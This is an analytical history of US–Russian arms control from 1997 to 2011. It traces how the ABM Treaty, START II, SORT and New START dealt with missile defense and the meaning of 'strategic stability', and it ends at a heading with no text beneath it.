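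On September 26, 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a set of documents on the ABM Treaty in New York. Two agreed statements distinguished theater missile defenses from strategic ones. A third document made the four former Soviet republics successors to the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, and a fourth provided for confidence-building measures on theater defenses.

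These demarcation agreements came closer to putting the 1990 wording into practice than anything else the two governments did about defenses in the decade. They turned one part of the offense–defense relationship into rules about particular systems. They also kept the 1972 bargain intact, which is why Moscow liked them and opponents of the ABM Treaty in the US Senate did not.

### Cologne and Moscow

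In the spring of 1999 Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act, which President Clinton signed in July. The act made it American policy to deploy a defense of the national territory against limited missile attack as soon as technology permitted. The ABM Treaty prohibited such a defense and the demarcation agreements could not allow it, so the United States would have to either leave the treaty or amend it, as Clinton hoped to do.

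Clinton met Yeltsin in Cologne between the vote in Congress and his own signature. In their *Joint Statement Between the United States and the Russian Federation* of June 20 (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1999), they spoke of the "fundamental importance" of the ABM Treaty and called it "a cornerstone of strategic stability". They also affirmed the two sides' "existing obligations" under Article XIII to consider changes in the strategic situation and possible proposals for increasing the treaty's "viability".

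Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told reporters that Russia had agreed "for the first time" to discuss changes that an American national defense might require, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Issues* (1999). He was right about a national defense specifically, since the changes Yeltsin had contemplated in 1992 were for a shared system. But the text commits Russia only to a duty to consider proposals, which it had already accepted in 1972. This was a small concession because Russia could still reject them.

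Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, repeated the exercise in Moscow on June 4, 2000, at greater length. Of the sixteen points in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), three carry most of the weight:

- **Point 5** reaffirms the ABM Treaty as "a cornerstone of strategic stability" and its "essential contribution" to cuts in offensive forces.
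- **Point 6** describes the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction as "a potentially significant change in the strategic situation".
- **Point 15** states that neither offensive nor defensive strategic arms can be "considered in isolation" from the other.

Point 15 is very close to the formula Gromyko brought to Geneva in 1985, and is firmer than anything in the 1990 statement. An American president had now signed almost the entire Soviet position on the offense–defense relationship. In return Clinton got point 6, whose language matches the treaty's provision for considering amendments, so each government had the wording it needed. A joint initiative later that year, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2000), repeated the "cornerstone" phrase.

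This had substance, since both governments called the treaty fundamental to stability and Clinton was trying to preserve it in some form. But Moscow meant the 1972 limits with the 1997 clarifications, while Washington meant limits loose enough to permit a national missile defense.

The 1990 text named a first strike as the danger that stability was supposed to prevent, but the statements of 1999 and 2000 also never mention one. The two presidents' 2000 statement on the *principles* of strategic stability defined the term no better than the 1990 text had. It tied the term mainly to one treaty, so the shared vocabulary came to depend on that treaty's survival.

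### The Russian parliament's conditions

The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, did not approve ratification until April 14, 2000, by a vote of 288 to 131. Putin, then acting president and president-elect, had argued for the treaty but warned that Russia would abandon "the whole system of treaties" on strategic arms if the United States left the ABM Treaty, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

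The ratification law, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, sets three main conditions:

- **Article 2** lists events that would entitle Russia to withdraw from START II. They include an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, a threatening nuclear buildup by other states, the deployment of nuclear weapons in countries that had joined NATO since January 1993, and weapons that interfere with Russia's early warning system.
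- **Article 4** requires the president to consult parliament and decide what to do about START II if the two countries have not concluded a further treaty by the end of 2003. Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in 1997 that this treaty, START III, would cut each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads.
- **Article 9** forbids Russia to bring START II into force until the United States has ratified the 1997 protocol and the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty.

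The link to missile defense follows from the narrow definition, because START II would have shrunk the Russian force that American defenses faced and removed the quickest way to enlarge it again. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2000), Russia made its approval depend on the "offense-defense bargain inherent in the ABM Treaty" because it feared that large American defenses could cancel its deterrent.

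Article 2 goes beyond the narrow definition of strategic stability. Early warning still fits that definition, because a country that cannot see an attack coming may lose its silo-based missiles before it can launch them. Nuclear weapons close to Russia's borders arguably fit too, since they leave less time to react. But the same clause covers any decision "in the field of military development" that threatens Russian security, whether by the United States, NATO or any other state, and that could mean almost anything. These are grounds for leaving a treaty, not a definition of strategic stability, and the law did not make withdrawal automatic. But they show that Russian legislators in 2000 would not judge a nuclear treaty by nuclear weapons alone.

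Article 9 had the most immediate effect. Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, told RFE/RL that Moscow would watch whether Washington answered ratification with similar steps or took it as proof of weakness and deployed a missile defense. Washington's response depended heavily on the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority and opponents of the ABM Treaty had vowed to defeat the 1997 agreements. The Senate never voted on them, and START II never entered into force.

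## Why did the United States leave the ABM Treaty?

President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting to build the national missile defense that Clinton had tried to allow by amending the ABM Treaty. In December he gave notice that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on June 13, 2002. Bush argued that the nuclear balance with Moscow was no longer the main problem, whereas Reagan had argued that defenses would make that balance more stable.

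### The speech of May 1, 2001

Bush made his case in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington, reprinted in full in the Arms Control Association's *President Bush’s Speech on Nuclear Strategy*. He said that Cold War security had rested on the "grim premise" that neither side would fire because both would perish, and that the ABM Treaty had written this into law by keeping both countries open to attack. He did not say this had been wrong at the time, but he argued that Russia now had an elected president and was "not our enemy", so he saw no reason to keep a treaty that "perpetuates a relationship based on distrust and mutual vulnerability".

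George W. Bush feared the few missiles that hostile smaller states might acquire. His example was Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The United States and its partners had turned Saddam Hussein back, but Bush thought they would have faced "a very different situation" if Hussein had been able to threaten them with nuclear weapons. A defense against a few missiles would weaken such threats, and Bush expected it to make hostile states less keen to acquire missiles.

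The defenses he described included interceptors based at sea or on aircraft, some of which would hit a missile early in its flight. Such defenses would have violated the treaty no matter who launched the missiles.

In the speech, Bush did not answer Andropov's 1983 argument that missile defenses create the potential for a first strike. His position relied heavily on the friendship between the two countries, which would make the argument irrelevant. If Russia expects no American attack, it has no need to worry about how many of its missiles would survive one. Bush also treated mutual vulnerability as a result of the treaty, but its main cause was the size of the two arsenals. A defense able to stop only a handful of missiles would leave Americans about as exposed to a Russian attack as before.

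Democratic leaders replied the next day. They questioned how urgent the threat was and whether the technology would work, and they warned that missile defenses could lead Russia to stop reducing its arsenal and China to enlarge its own.

### The new strategic framework

Bush promised to replace the treaty with a "new framework", which his officials came to call the new strategic framework, but he gave few details. Daalder and Lindsay (2001) complained in *Missile defense plan short on substance* that he had not explained what kind of defenses he wanted or how far he would cut the nuclear arsenal. Over the next year, the framework came to mean cuts that each country would choose for itself, missile defenses without agreed limits, and cooperation with Russia on issues from terrorism to trade.

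The Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon study that Congress had required, applied the idea to American forces. In his foreword to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Report* (2002), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that the United States would no longer size its forces as though Russia were a smaller Soviet Union. A "New Triad" would replace the old one of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. It consisted of nuclear and conventional strike weapons, defenses, and an industrial base that could produce new weapons quickly.

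Douglas Feith (2002), in *US Congressional Testimony, February 2002*, who was then under secretary of defense for policy, explained to senators why the administration did not want to negotiate the new balance with Moscow. He offered several reasons:

- **Relations.** Washington does not negotiate with Britain or France over what nuclear forces they may have. Feith admitted that relations with Russia were not yet comparable, but he thought that talks in the Cold War style would keep them from improving.
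- **Bargaining chips.** In a negotiation each side has a reason to keep weapons it no longer needs, because it can trade them. The cuts would therefore come later.
- **Changing threats.** A treaty might fix forces at a level that later proved too high or too low. A government that felt threatened would also ignore its limits, as Russia had done in 1995 with a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

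Feith's point about bargaining chips is good, and the elder Bush's letter to Nixon in June 1990 shows the attitude he had in mind. The Russian breach of 1995 is weaker evidence, because although it shows that a government may break a treaty, an informal understanding is even easier to drop. Flexibility also has a drawback that Feith did not discuss. The freer the United States was to change its forces, the less Russia could predict them, and the 1990 statement had made predictability an aim alongside strategic stability.

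Feith's plan divided American warheads into an "operationally deployed" force, available immediately or within days, and a "responsive" force in storage, which the United States could put back on missiles and bombers over weeks to years. Only the operationally deployed force would shrink to the announced level of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads. In his prepared text, Feith put "stability" in quotation marks, using it to refer to what people used to believe about the balance of terror.

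The unofficial excerpts from the classified review in the U.S. Department of Defense's *NPR 2002* (2002) are more guarded about Russia than the public statements. The Pentagon's planners considered a nuclear conflict with Russia "plausible" but "not expected", and they called the new force level a step away from "the Cold War policy of mutual vulnerability". They added that the United States might have to revise its forces if relations worsened significantly.

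They also suggested that demonstrating long-range precision weapons linked to real-time intelligence might discourage a potential adversary "from investing heavily in mobile ballistic missiles". Mobile missiles were among the survivable weapons that the 1990 statement had encouraged. Although the passage does not name Russia, a Russian planner who read it would have had good reason to count conventional precision strike as part of the strategic balance.

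Bush's officials mostly avoided the term "strategic stability", but their framework made nuclear safety depend on good political relations, which is close to the third and broadest of Warner's senses. Moscow wanted to keep talking about treaties and numbers of weapons. The usual summary, that Russia broadened the idea of strategic stability while the United States narrowed it, therefore fits these years badly.

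### The talks of 2001

Bush and Putin met four times between June and November. At Genoa on July 22 they announced consultations on "the interrelated subjects of offensive and defensive systems". The phrase was nearly Gromyko's wording of January 1985, and once again each government could accept it without changing its position. It did not define the relationship or commit either side to accept limits on defenses.

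On November 13, in Washington, Bush told Putin that the United States would reduce its operationally deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, and he asked for nothing in return. At the Russian embassy the same day, Putin said that Russia proposed at least a threefold cut, to the minimum needed for "strategic equilibrium", and that he wanted a "reliable and verifiable agreement". They agreed only to keep talking about the ABM Treaty. Bush said they had "different points of view", and Putin said Russia's position had not changed.

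The Americans also proposed that the two countries leave the treaty together. Putin refused, but he had been willing to change the treaty. Hours after the American announcement in December, he told the Financial Times that "we were prepared for certain modifications", as AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001) reported. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin takes high road over ABM pact withdrawal* adds that he showed some irritation in the interview at how the Americans had negotiated.

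Russia did not refuse every change to the treaty or leave Bush with no choice but to withdraw. It is less clear that the two sides could have reached a deal. Bush wanted to explore every kind of interceptor and to defend all fifty states, and a treaty amended far enough to permit that would have prohibited very little.

### "Mistaken", but no threat

Bush announced the withdrawal on December 13. The ABM Treaty allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". In its diplomatic note, printed in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited two such events. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to states and other groups, some of which were prepared to use them against Americans, and a number of states were developing long-range missiles. The United States concluded that it had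 to develop, test and deploy defenses for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

Bush had announced the policy in May 2001, so the attacks of September 11 cannot explain it, and the attackers had not used missiles. But the attacks made it easier to argue that the threat of retaliation would not deter some enemies, and Bush cited them when he announced the withdrawal that December.

The claim that withdrawal was urgent is harder to assess. According to excerpts from the posture review, the Pentagon had chosen only one system for deployment, the PAC-3, a theater defense, and thought emergency defenses might be possible between 2003 and 2008. In 2001 the treaty was therefore blocking tests and development, not yet a finished national defense. This supports both Bush's complaint that the treaty kept him from exploring his options and the critics' view that there was still time to negotiate.

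Putin replied the same day. Lavrov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, sent the full statement to the UN in his *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001). Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said "with complete confidence" that it "does not create a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation".

Putin thought Russia was safe because it had long possessed "an effective system for overcoming anti-missile defence". Bush reached the same conclusion because he no longer considered the two countries enemies. Putin's reasoning would hold only as long as Russian missiles could beat American defenses.

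Putin objected to the decision on other grounds. He called the ABM Treaty a pillar of the legal system for disarmament and warned against "a legal vacuum in the field of strategic stability". He appears to have used "strategic stability" to mean a condition that binding agreements uphold, so he asked for a new framework and for legally binding cuts to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads. The White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed his statement and agreed that Russia faced no threat, but did not mention that he had called the decision "mistaken".

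### The end of START II

The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. On June 14 the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. That treaty had never entered into force, so Russia was giving up only the duty under international law to avoid defeating the purpose of an accepted treaty before it takes effect.

Each government blamed the other for the failure to bring START II and the 1997 agreements into force. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia had ratified them in 2000 on the understanding that Washington would do the same, and that Washington had refused. This was imprecise, since the Senate had approved START II itself but none of the 1997 documents. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to Bush a few days later that Russia had attached "unacceptable conditions" to its ratification.

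Both accounts are incomplete. Russia did set conditions, and the opposition in the Senate predated the Bush administration. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) called the Russian announcement "more symbolic than substantive", because START II was already unlikely to enter into force. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended any remaining chance that it would.

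### What SORT and the declaration kept from 1990

By then Bush and Putin had signed a replacement, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of May 24, 2002, also called the Moscow Treaty. It has five short articles. Bush had been ready to make his cuts without a treaty, but he told the Senate that he and Putin had agreed on a binding document because it would outlast both their presidencies. Putin got a treaty, but he had asked in December for "irreversible and verifiable" cuts, and SORT contains no rule that makes them either.

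The two presidents also issued a long *Joint Declaration by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2002) on the new strategic relationship between their countries. Together the two texts show how much of the June 1990 program survived.

| June 1990 | May 2002 |
|---|---|
| Further reductions | 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads each by December 31, 2012 |
| Fewer warheads on each missile or bomber; measures on heavy missiles and land-based MIRVs | Each side decides the "composition and structure" of its forces |
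| More survivable forces and weaker incentives for a first strike | No mention |
| An "appropriate relationship" between offense and defense | Information on missile defense programs, visits to tests, study of joint projects |
| Transparency and predictability | START I's inspections, which would end in December 2009, and further measures "to be agreed" |
| Strategic stability as an aim | "Strategic security" and "international stability" |

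SORT continued the reductions but abandoned the theory used to decide which reductions were worth making. A smaller arsenal can be less stable in a crisis than a larger one if its warheads are concentrated in fewer places. In an extreme case, Russia could have put 1,540 of its 2,200 warheads in 154 silos, because START I, still in force, permitted it 154 heavy missiles with ten warheads each. An attacker could then have targeted all of those silos with 308 warheads, two per silo. As far as is known, Russia had no plan to do exactly this, but SORT did not include START II's ban on it.

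SORT was loose in other ways too. It did not define a strategic warhead, and it set no interim targets, so either side could stay above the ceiling until the last day of 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Either could withdraw on three months' notice without claiming any extraordinary event. START I's inspections were due to end about three years before the deadline for the cuts. Bush saw no problem with this because he thought there was "no longer the need to narrowly regulate every step we each take".

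Defenses remained the main point of disagreement. On the day he and Bush signed SORT in Moscow, Putin said that the two sides had confirmed the Genoa agreement on offensive and defensive systems, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (2002). The treaty's preamble refers to Genoa, but the Bush administration's commentary for the Senate stated that this language "does not imply any restrictions or obligations relating to defensive programs". It added that the phrase "mutual security" did not imply "a specific relationship between the Parties' forces". In 1990 the two governments had promised to look for such a relationship.

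Russia received information and access. Most of the declaration's measures resemble those Washington offered in the late 1980s instead of limits on SDI.

The declaration covers subjects as varied as Afghanistan, Nagorno-Karabakh, Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, media and HIV/AIDS. Its breadth recalls the "new concept of strategic stability" that Gorbachev proposed to the elder Bush in July 1991, but the declaration never uses the term "strategic stability". Both presidents still used the term separately, without explaining what they meant by it. Putin said at the signing that their two countries were "particularly responsible" for strategic stability, and Bush assured the Senate that SORT contributed to it.

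### The dispute over consequences

Less than six months after Bush gave notice of the withdrawal, Russia signed a treaty, SORT, to reduce its nuclear forces by roughly two-thirds. Defenders of the withdrawal can cite this against the Democratic leaders' warning that Russia might stop reducing those forces. SORT took effect in June 2003, when Bush and Putin also declared that they intended to pursue joint missile defense projects. This is good evidence that the withdrawal did not halt reductions, but not that it helped bring them about, because Bush had announced the American cuts a month before he gave notice and Putin already wanted lower numbers.

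The Russian response was muted. In June 2002 one official told reporters in Kyrgyzstan that the American defense existed "in virtual space, not in reality", so there was "no need for retaliation" (Bellona, 2002). Others were angrier. Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Duma's foreign affairs committee, called the withdrawal a "big political mistake" that freed Russia from the terms of START II. A Russian military weekly, quoted by the arms control website STAR Site (2002), conceded that Moscow had lost the dispute and gained nothing, because no international law now limited American missile defenses.

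The official's remark also explains why Moscow's mild response proves less than it seems to. The Arms Control Association suggested at the time that Moscow was calm partly because it did not expect the United States to deploy a national defense soon. A government can be unworried about a defense that does not yet exist and still object when it is built. But Putin's statement rules out the claim that Russia regarded the withdrawal itself as an immediate danger. Lewis Dunn, in *Hard, but Necessary*, writes that Moscow has "consistently held" that enhanced American defenses threaten its deterrent. Putin did not say this in December 2001, although he was speaking of the decision to leave the treaty and not of any particular system.

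The critics' complaint about START II is stronger as a point about crisis stability than as an account of the treaty's history. After the withdrawal in June 2002, Russia had no commitment to give up its land-based missiles with MIRVs, but the ban on them had never taken effect. To bring it into force, Bush would have had to get the 1997 agreements through the Senate and stay in the ABM Treaty, and he wanted to do neither. The United States planned to retire its own fifty ten-warhead missiles anyway. It made no serious effort in SORT to get Russia to do the same, which follows from the belief that Russian forces no longer mattered much.

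Critics also blame the withdrawal for the weapons that Putin announced in 2018. The withdrawal came first, but sixteen years passed between the two, and much else went wrong in that time. Writing in 2017, Zolotarev says that Russia reacted to the withdrawal "unemotionally". He gives it only two sentences and writes far more about the enlargement of NATO and the revolutions in Georgia and Ukraine. His is only one Russian account, however, and it cannot establish why Russia began developing the weapons. Showing that the withdrawal caused them would require evidence of when Moscow started each program and how it expected American defenses to develop.

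## How did New START deal with missile defense?

START I was due to expire in December 2009, and SORT had no inspections of its own, so the two governments were about to lose the right to inspect each other's missiles. Russia had proposed work on a successor in the autumn of 2005, but the Bush administration was not ready for it, according to Sergei Lavrov, by then foreign minister, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Transcript of Remarks and Response to Media Questions* (2010). President Barack Obama was ready. He and President Dmitry Medvedev agreed in London on April 1, 2009 to negotiate a new treaty, and they signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. As Lavrov pointed out, no earlier agreement of this kind dated from a time without legal limits on strategic missile defenses. (SORT came close, since Bush and Putin signed it three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended.)

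### How the link got into the talks

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, later wrote a memoir of the talks. At a seminar on the book, according to NTI, she said that a joint statement by the presidents confining the treaty to offensive arms had helped her resist Russian efforts to bring in missile defense. According to the memoir, as cited in CEPA's *A New START*, she once decided to bang on the table while reminding the Russians that defenses were not part of the negotiation.

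According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, however, Obama agreed in London to wording that recognized a link between offense and defense. Both accounts can be true, since a government can acknowledge that link and still refuse to bargain over missile defense. This is roughly how the treaty handled the issue.

WikiLeaks' *Cable 09GENEVA511* (2009), a leaked American report from Geneva, lists what the Russians wanted in June 2009, when the delegations were drafting a Joint Understanding for the presidents to sign. They asked for a provision on the relationship between offensive and defensive arms. They also asked that each side determine the composition and structure of its own forces, as in SORT, and that "strategic offensive arms" replace "strategic nuclear forces" throughout. The new term could include long-range missiles with conventional warheads. Just before the summit, the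 Kremlin adviser Sergei Prikhodko repeated the request about missile defense to the Associated Press, as Common Dreams (2009) noted.

Obama and Medvedev signed the Understanding in Moscow on July 6, and the Russians got all three changes. The fifth item in *The Joint Understanding for The Start Follow On Treaty* (White House, 2009) called for "a provision on the interrelationship" of offensive and defensive arms, and the sixth called for one on the impact of non-nuclear missiles on strategic stability. Neither item indicated what its provision would contain. Gromyko had used the word "interrelationship" in 1985, and it was still useful for the same reason.

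### New plans for Europe

In September 2009 Obama dropped his predecessor's plan for ten long-range interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. He did this partly as a concession to Russia, according to The Washington Times (2010). In their place he planned to use the SM-3, a smaller interceptor, first on ships and later on land. According to the Arms Control Association, land-based SM-3s would go to Romania in 2015 and Poland in 2018. A new version, the SM-3 IIB, would follow in 2020 and was supposed to have some capability against long-range missiles.

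Obama's plan for missile defense in Europe removed the system Moscow had been complaining about, but it also created a new problem for the negotiators. The Bush plan had a small, fixed number, while Obama's would add more and better interceptors for a decade, about as long as the treaty was going to last. In April 2010 Lavrov accepted that the first stages were regional and posed no risk to Russian strategic forces, but he worried about the later stages.

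### The demand of February 2010

By late January the Americans thought the negotiations were finished. The Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear* reports that James Jones, the national security adviser, and Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had gone to Moscow to settle verification, and that Obama and Medvedev approved a deal in principle by telephone on January 27. One official told Obama, "We're done, sir," according to a New York Times story summarized in cakra401's *Obama Intervened Frequently in Arms Control Talks* (2010).

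Russian negotiators went on to demand a pledge that the United States would make no further changes to its missile defense plans, and in another call in February Medvedev would not drop the demand. The Ploughshares Fund's *Obama intervened often in START negotiations* quotes advisers who said Obama replied, "Dmitry, we agreed," and added that he would rather lose the treaty than go down that path. This is the American account, from people who wanted Obama to look firm. Still, it fits Gottemoeller's memoir, which Linton Brooks, the last American negotiator of START I, reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *Negotiating the New START Treaty*. He found that the memoir showed Russian negotiators going back on positions they had already accepted.

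One possible reason Moscow reopened the question is that Romania's president announced on February 4 that his country would host American interceptors, apparently before Washington had told the Russians privately. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the Russian complaints rang "somewhat hollow", because the September plan had already included land-based SM-3s. Dmitri Trenin, head of the Carnegie Moscow Center, offered the New York Times a simpler explanation: the Russians believed Obama needed the treaty more than they did and would make concessions to get it. The two explanations are compatible, since the Romanian announcement could have both annoyed the Russians and given them a good excuse to reopen the question.

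The pledge sounds modest, since the Times described it as freezing the American plans rather than cancelling them, so even the SM-3 IIB might have gone ahead. Obama presumably refused because any limit on missile defense would have kept the Senate from approving the treaty. The 1997 agreements had already met the same opposition there.

Medvedev eventually accepted an American proposal that each government issue its own nonbinding statement on missile defense. The Arms Control Association counted 14 meetings and telephone calls between the presidents before they announced the treaty on March 26. The Los Angeles Times reported that when word of the deal came out, neither government would explain how it had solved the missile defense problem.

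### What the treaty says about defenses

The preamble to New START (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) states that an "interrelationship" exists between strategic offensive and defensive arms, that it "will become more important" as nuclear arsenals shrink, and that "current" defenses do not undermine the "viability and effectiveness" of either side's offensive arms.

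The first two statements about missile defense in New START's preamble are hard to dispute: offensive and defensive arms are related, and the relationship matters more as arsenals shrink. A hundred perfect interceptors could stop about 6 percent of 1,550 warheads, the treaty's limit on deployed warheads, but a third of 300. In 1990, though, Washington and Moscow had promised to seek an "appropriate" relationship between offense and defense, whereas in 2010 they only acknowledged that a relationship existed.

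The compromise depends on the word "current" in the third claim. An American senator could read the sentence as a Russian admission that the defenses were harmless, while a Russian deputy could read it as a description of April 2010 and conclude that the treaty depended on defenses staying roughly as they were. Lavrov took the second view two days before the signing, when he said that the treaty assumed the parties' "existing levels" of defenses.

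He also said that the link was now in "a legally binding form". The sentence about the link is part of a binding treaty, but it states a fact, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. It is also in the preamble, which normally helps to interpret a treaty's articles and creates no duties of its own.

The preamble might make a difference to one article, Article XIV, which lets a party leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. An American could object that a new interceptor is unrelated to the subject matter, which is offensive arms. The preamble gives Russia an answer by linking offensive and defensive arms, but Russia hardly needed one because each party judges for itself whether the condition is met.

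New START's only binding limit on missile defenses is in Article V. Neither side may put interceptors in launchers built for land- or submarine-based strategic missiles, or put such missiles in launchers built for interceptors. The article exempts silos that a party had converted before signing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the American military had no plans to convert any more, so the ban did not affect its plans at the time. Under Article III, interceptors do not count as ballistic missiles.

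### Conventional warheads

New START allows each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. For missiles, it counts every reentry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead to its target, whether or not the warhead is nuclear. If the United States had put four conventional warheads on each of 20 submarine missiles, it would have used up 80 of its 1,550 warheads and 20 of its 700 delivery vehicles. The rule left room for a small conventional force, but a large one would have displaced many nuclear weapons. It probably also spared inspectors some arguments about what a missile carried.

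The treaty's treatment of conventionally armed strategic missiles was a real Russian gain and, unlike the wording on defenses, included numerical limits. Lavrov called conventionally armed strategic weapons "destabilizing" and said the agreement would be a starting point for further talks about them. The preamble is more neutral. It describes the two governments as "mindful of the impact of conventionally armed ICBMs and SLBMs on strategic stability" (SLBMs are submarine-launched ballistic missiles), but leaves open whether that impact is good or bad.

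That clause is also the only place in the preamble or the sixteen articles where the term "strategic stability" appears. So the next time an American president signed a nuclear treaty that mentioned strategic stability, the text tied it to conventional weapons. This usage covers a broad range of weapons, though the condition it describes may be narrow.

The counting rule had a large gap because it covered ballistic missiles but not boost-glide weapons, which the United States was also working on. These weapons are launched by a rocket and then glide through the atmosphere for much of their flight. Conventional cruise missiles were outside the limits too. Article V only allows a party that believes a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" is emerging to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that oversaw the treaty. It does not specify what happens if the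 two sides disagree.

### The statements of April 7

The day before the signing, the governments issued the statements they had agreed to issue. The U.S. Department of Defense (2010) publishes both.

The two sentences of the Russian statement set slightly different standards. Under the first, New START can be "effective and viable" only if there is no qualitative or quantitative build-up in American missile defenses. The second is narrower, treating a build-up as an extraordinary event under Article XIV if it would "give rise to a threat" to Russia's strategic nuclear forces. Russian diplomats seem to have preferred a standard in between, objecting to "substantial" quantitative improvements in a statement to the OSCE, the European security organization.

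The United States acknowledged the Russian statement in its own and said that its missile defenses were "not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia". It would continue "improving and deploying" them to defend against limited attacks and to help strengthen "stability in key regions". Taken literally, this meant that before the treaty existed, the United States had announced that it would do what Russia said would make the treaty unworkable.

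In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START treaty signed* (2010), Pavel Podvig called the wording on defenses more or less what people had expected and pointed to the similar Soviet statement of 1991. Obukhov had used the phrase "effective and viable" that June, but he could point to the ABM Treaty. Anyone could date an American withdrawal from that treaty, while deciding whether a build-up threatens Russian forces takes judgment. Lavrov said openly that Russia would make that judgment itself: "Of course, we ourselves will determine the extent of such influence."

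The two statements also addressed different questions. The American one explained what the defenses were for. The Hindu quotes Lavrov's reply, borrowed from Bismarck, that in military affairs one judges "not intentions but capabilities". Even if Washington was sincere in saying that the defenses were meant for Iran and North Korea, that did not answer his concern about what they could do.

Some Russians read the treaty much as the Americans did. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, thought it was balanced and said a treaty on strategic arms could not have limited missile defense. Aleksei Pushkov, a television host, expected critics to call the agreement a face-saving fig leaf for Russia, and asked whether Moscow should have signed something without "any kind of serious guarantee".

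### The Senate and the Duma

The treaty's critics in Washington suspected that Obama had promised more than the text showed. In June 2010 Gottemoeller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there had been "no backroom deals". Senator Jim DeMint still wanted to see the negotiating record, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Secret Russian Deal on New START*.

The Senate approved the treaty on December 22, 2010, in a resolution with fourteen conditions, three understandings and twelve declarations. The Duma had been ready to pass a one-paragraph approval. After the Senate vote, it decided to hold three readings, which it had not previously done for a treaty, and wrote a much longer law with the foreign and defense ministries. *New START Ratification in Russia* (Sokov 2011) describes the Russian package as a deliberate reply to the American one. The Duma passed the law on January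 25, 2011, by 350 votes to 96.

The American column below comes from the U.S. Senate's *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010). The Russian column draws on Sokov and on a State Department translation of the draft law, printed in Arms Control Wonk's *Russian New START Resolution* (2011). Later changes to the draft were mostly editorial, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russia ratified New START* (2011).

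| | US Senate | Russian law and Duma declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The preamble | Creates no legal obligation | Has "indisputable significance" for what the parties intended |
| Better American defenses | Will continue, and would not justify a Russian withdrawal | May justify withdrawal if they can "significantly" reduce the effectiveness of Russia's strategic forces |
| New long-range conventional weapons | Fall outside the treaty unless they meet its existing definitions | The joint commission should decide whether the treaty covers them before anyone deploys them |
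| Future talks on tactical nuclear weapons | Should exclude missile defense | Should take missile defense, conventional weapons and space into account |

The Senate and the Duma disagreed less about the preamble than it appears. The Senate was right that the preamble imposes no obligations, and the Duma claimed mainly that it shows what the parties meant. But the Russian ratification law changes the preamble's wording. The preamble says that "current strategic defensive arms" do not undermine the other side's forces, while the second article of the law refers only to "the strategic defensive arms of one Party". Omitting "current" turns an observation about defenses in 2010 into a condition for carrying out the treaty for as long as it lasts.

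The Senate edited the preamble too, on conventional weapons. Obama had signed a text that was mindful of their impact on strategic stability. In one of its declarations, the Senate found that long-range conventional weapons "do not affect strategic stability" between the two countries as long as they are not based together with nuclear ones. (In a separate condition it asked the president how to reduce the risk of "a resulting claim" that they might, so it had evidently heard the argument.)

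In another declaration, the Senate went further and stated that "strategic stability can be enhanced by strategic defensive measures" at a time when weapons of mass destruction and missiles were spreading. It also hoped that both countries would move away from a relationship based on mutual assured destruction, and that Russia would stop seeing strong defenses as a threat to the overall balance. This broad use of the term is close to Reagan's position. The Duma's declaration affirmed the Russian view of offense and defense, so the two legislatures attached opposite meanings of strategic stability to the same treaty within five weeks of each other.

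Russia's other grounds for withdrawing from New START resemble those in its 2000 law on START II, including the open-ended clause on military decisions that could threaten Russian security. The New START law, like the earlier one, left the president free to try other measures before withdrawing.

New START gave no figure for how many interceptors would be too many. Russia's Communist deputies proposed a threshold of 200 interceptors able to stop intermediate-range missiles. Sokov finds this surprisingly high, since Moscow had objected fiercely to Bush's plan for ten interceptors in Poland, and he suggests that it showed American negotiators where Russia might be flexible. The number should not be given too much weight, because the majority rejected the Communist draft and the Communists said they would vote against the treaty anyway. But it does show that a threshold could have been written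 down. Omitting one left Russia free to decide later how many interceptors were too many, but it also gave the United States no particular reason to stop at any number.

### Harmless, or only postponed?

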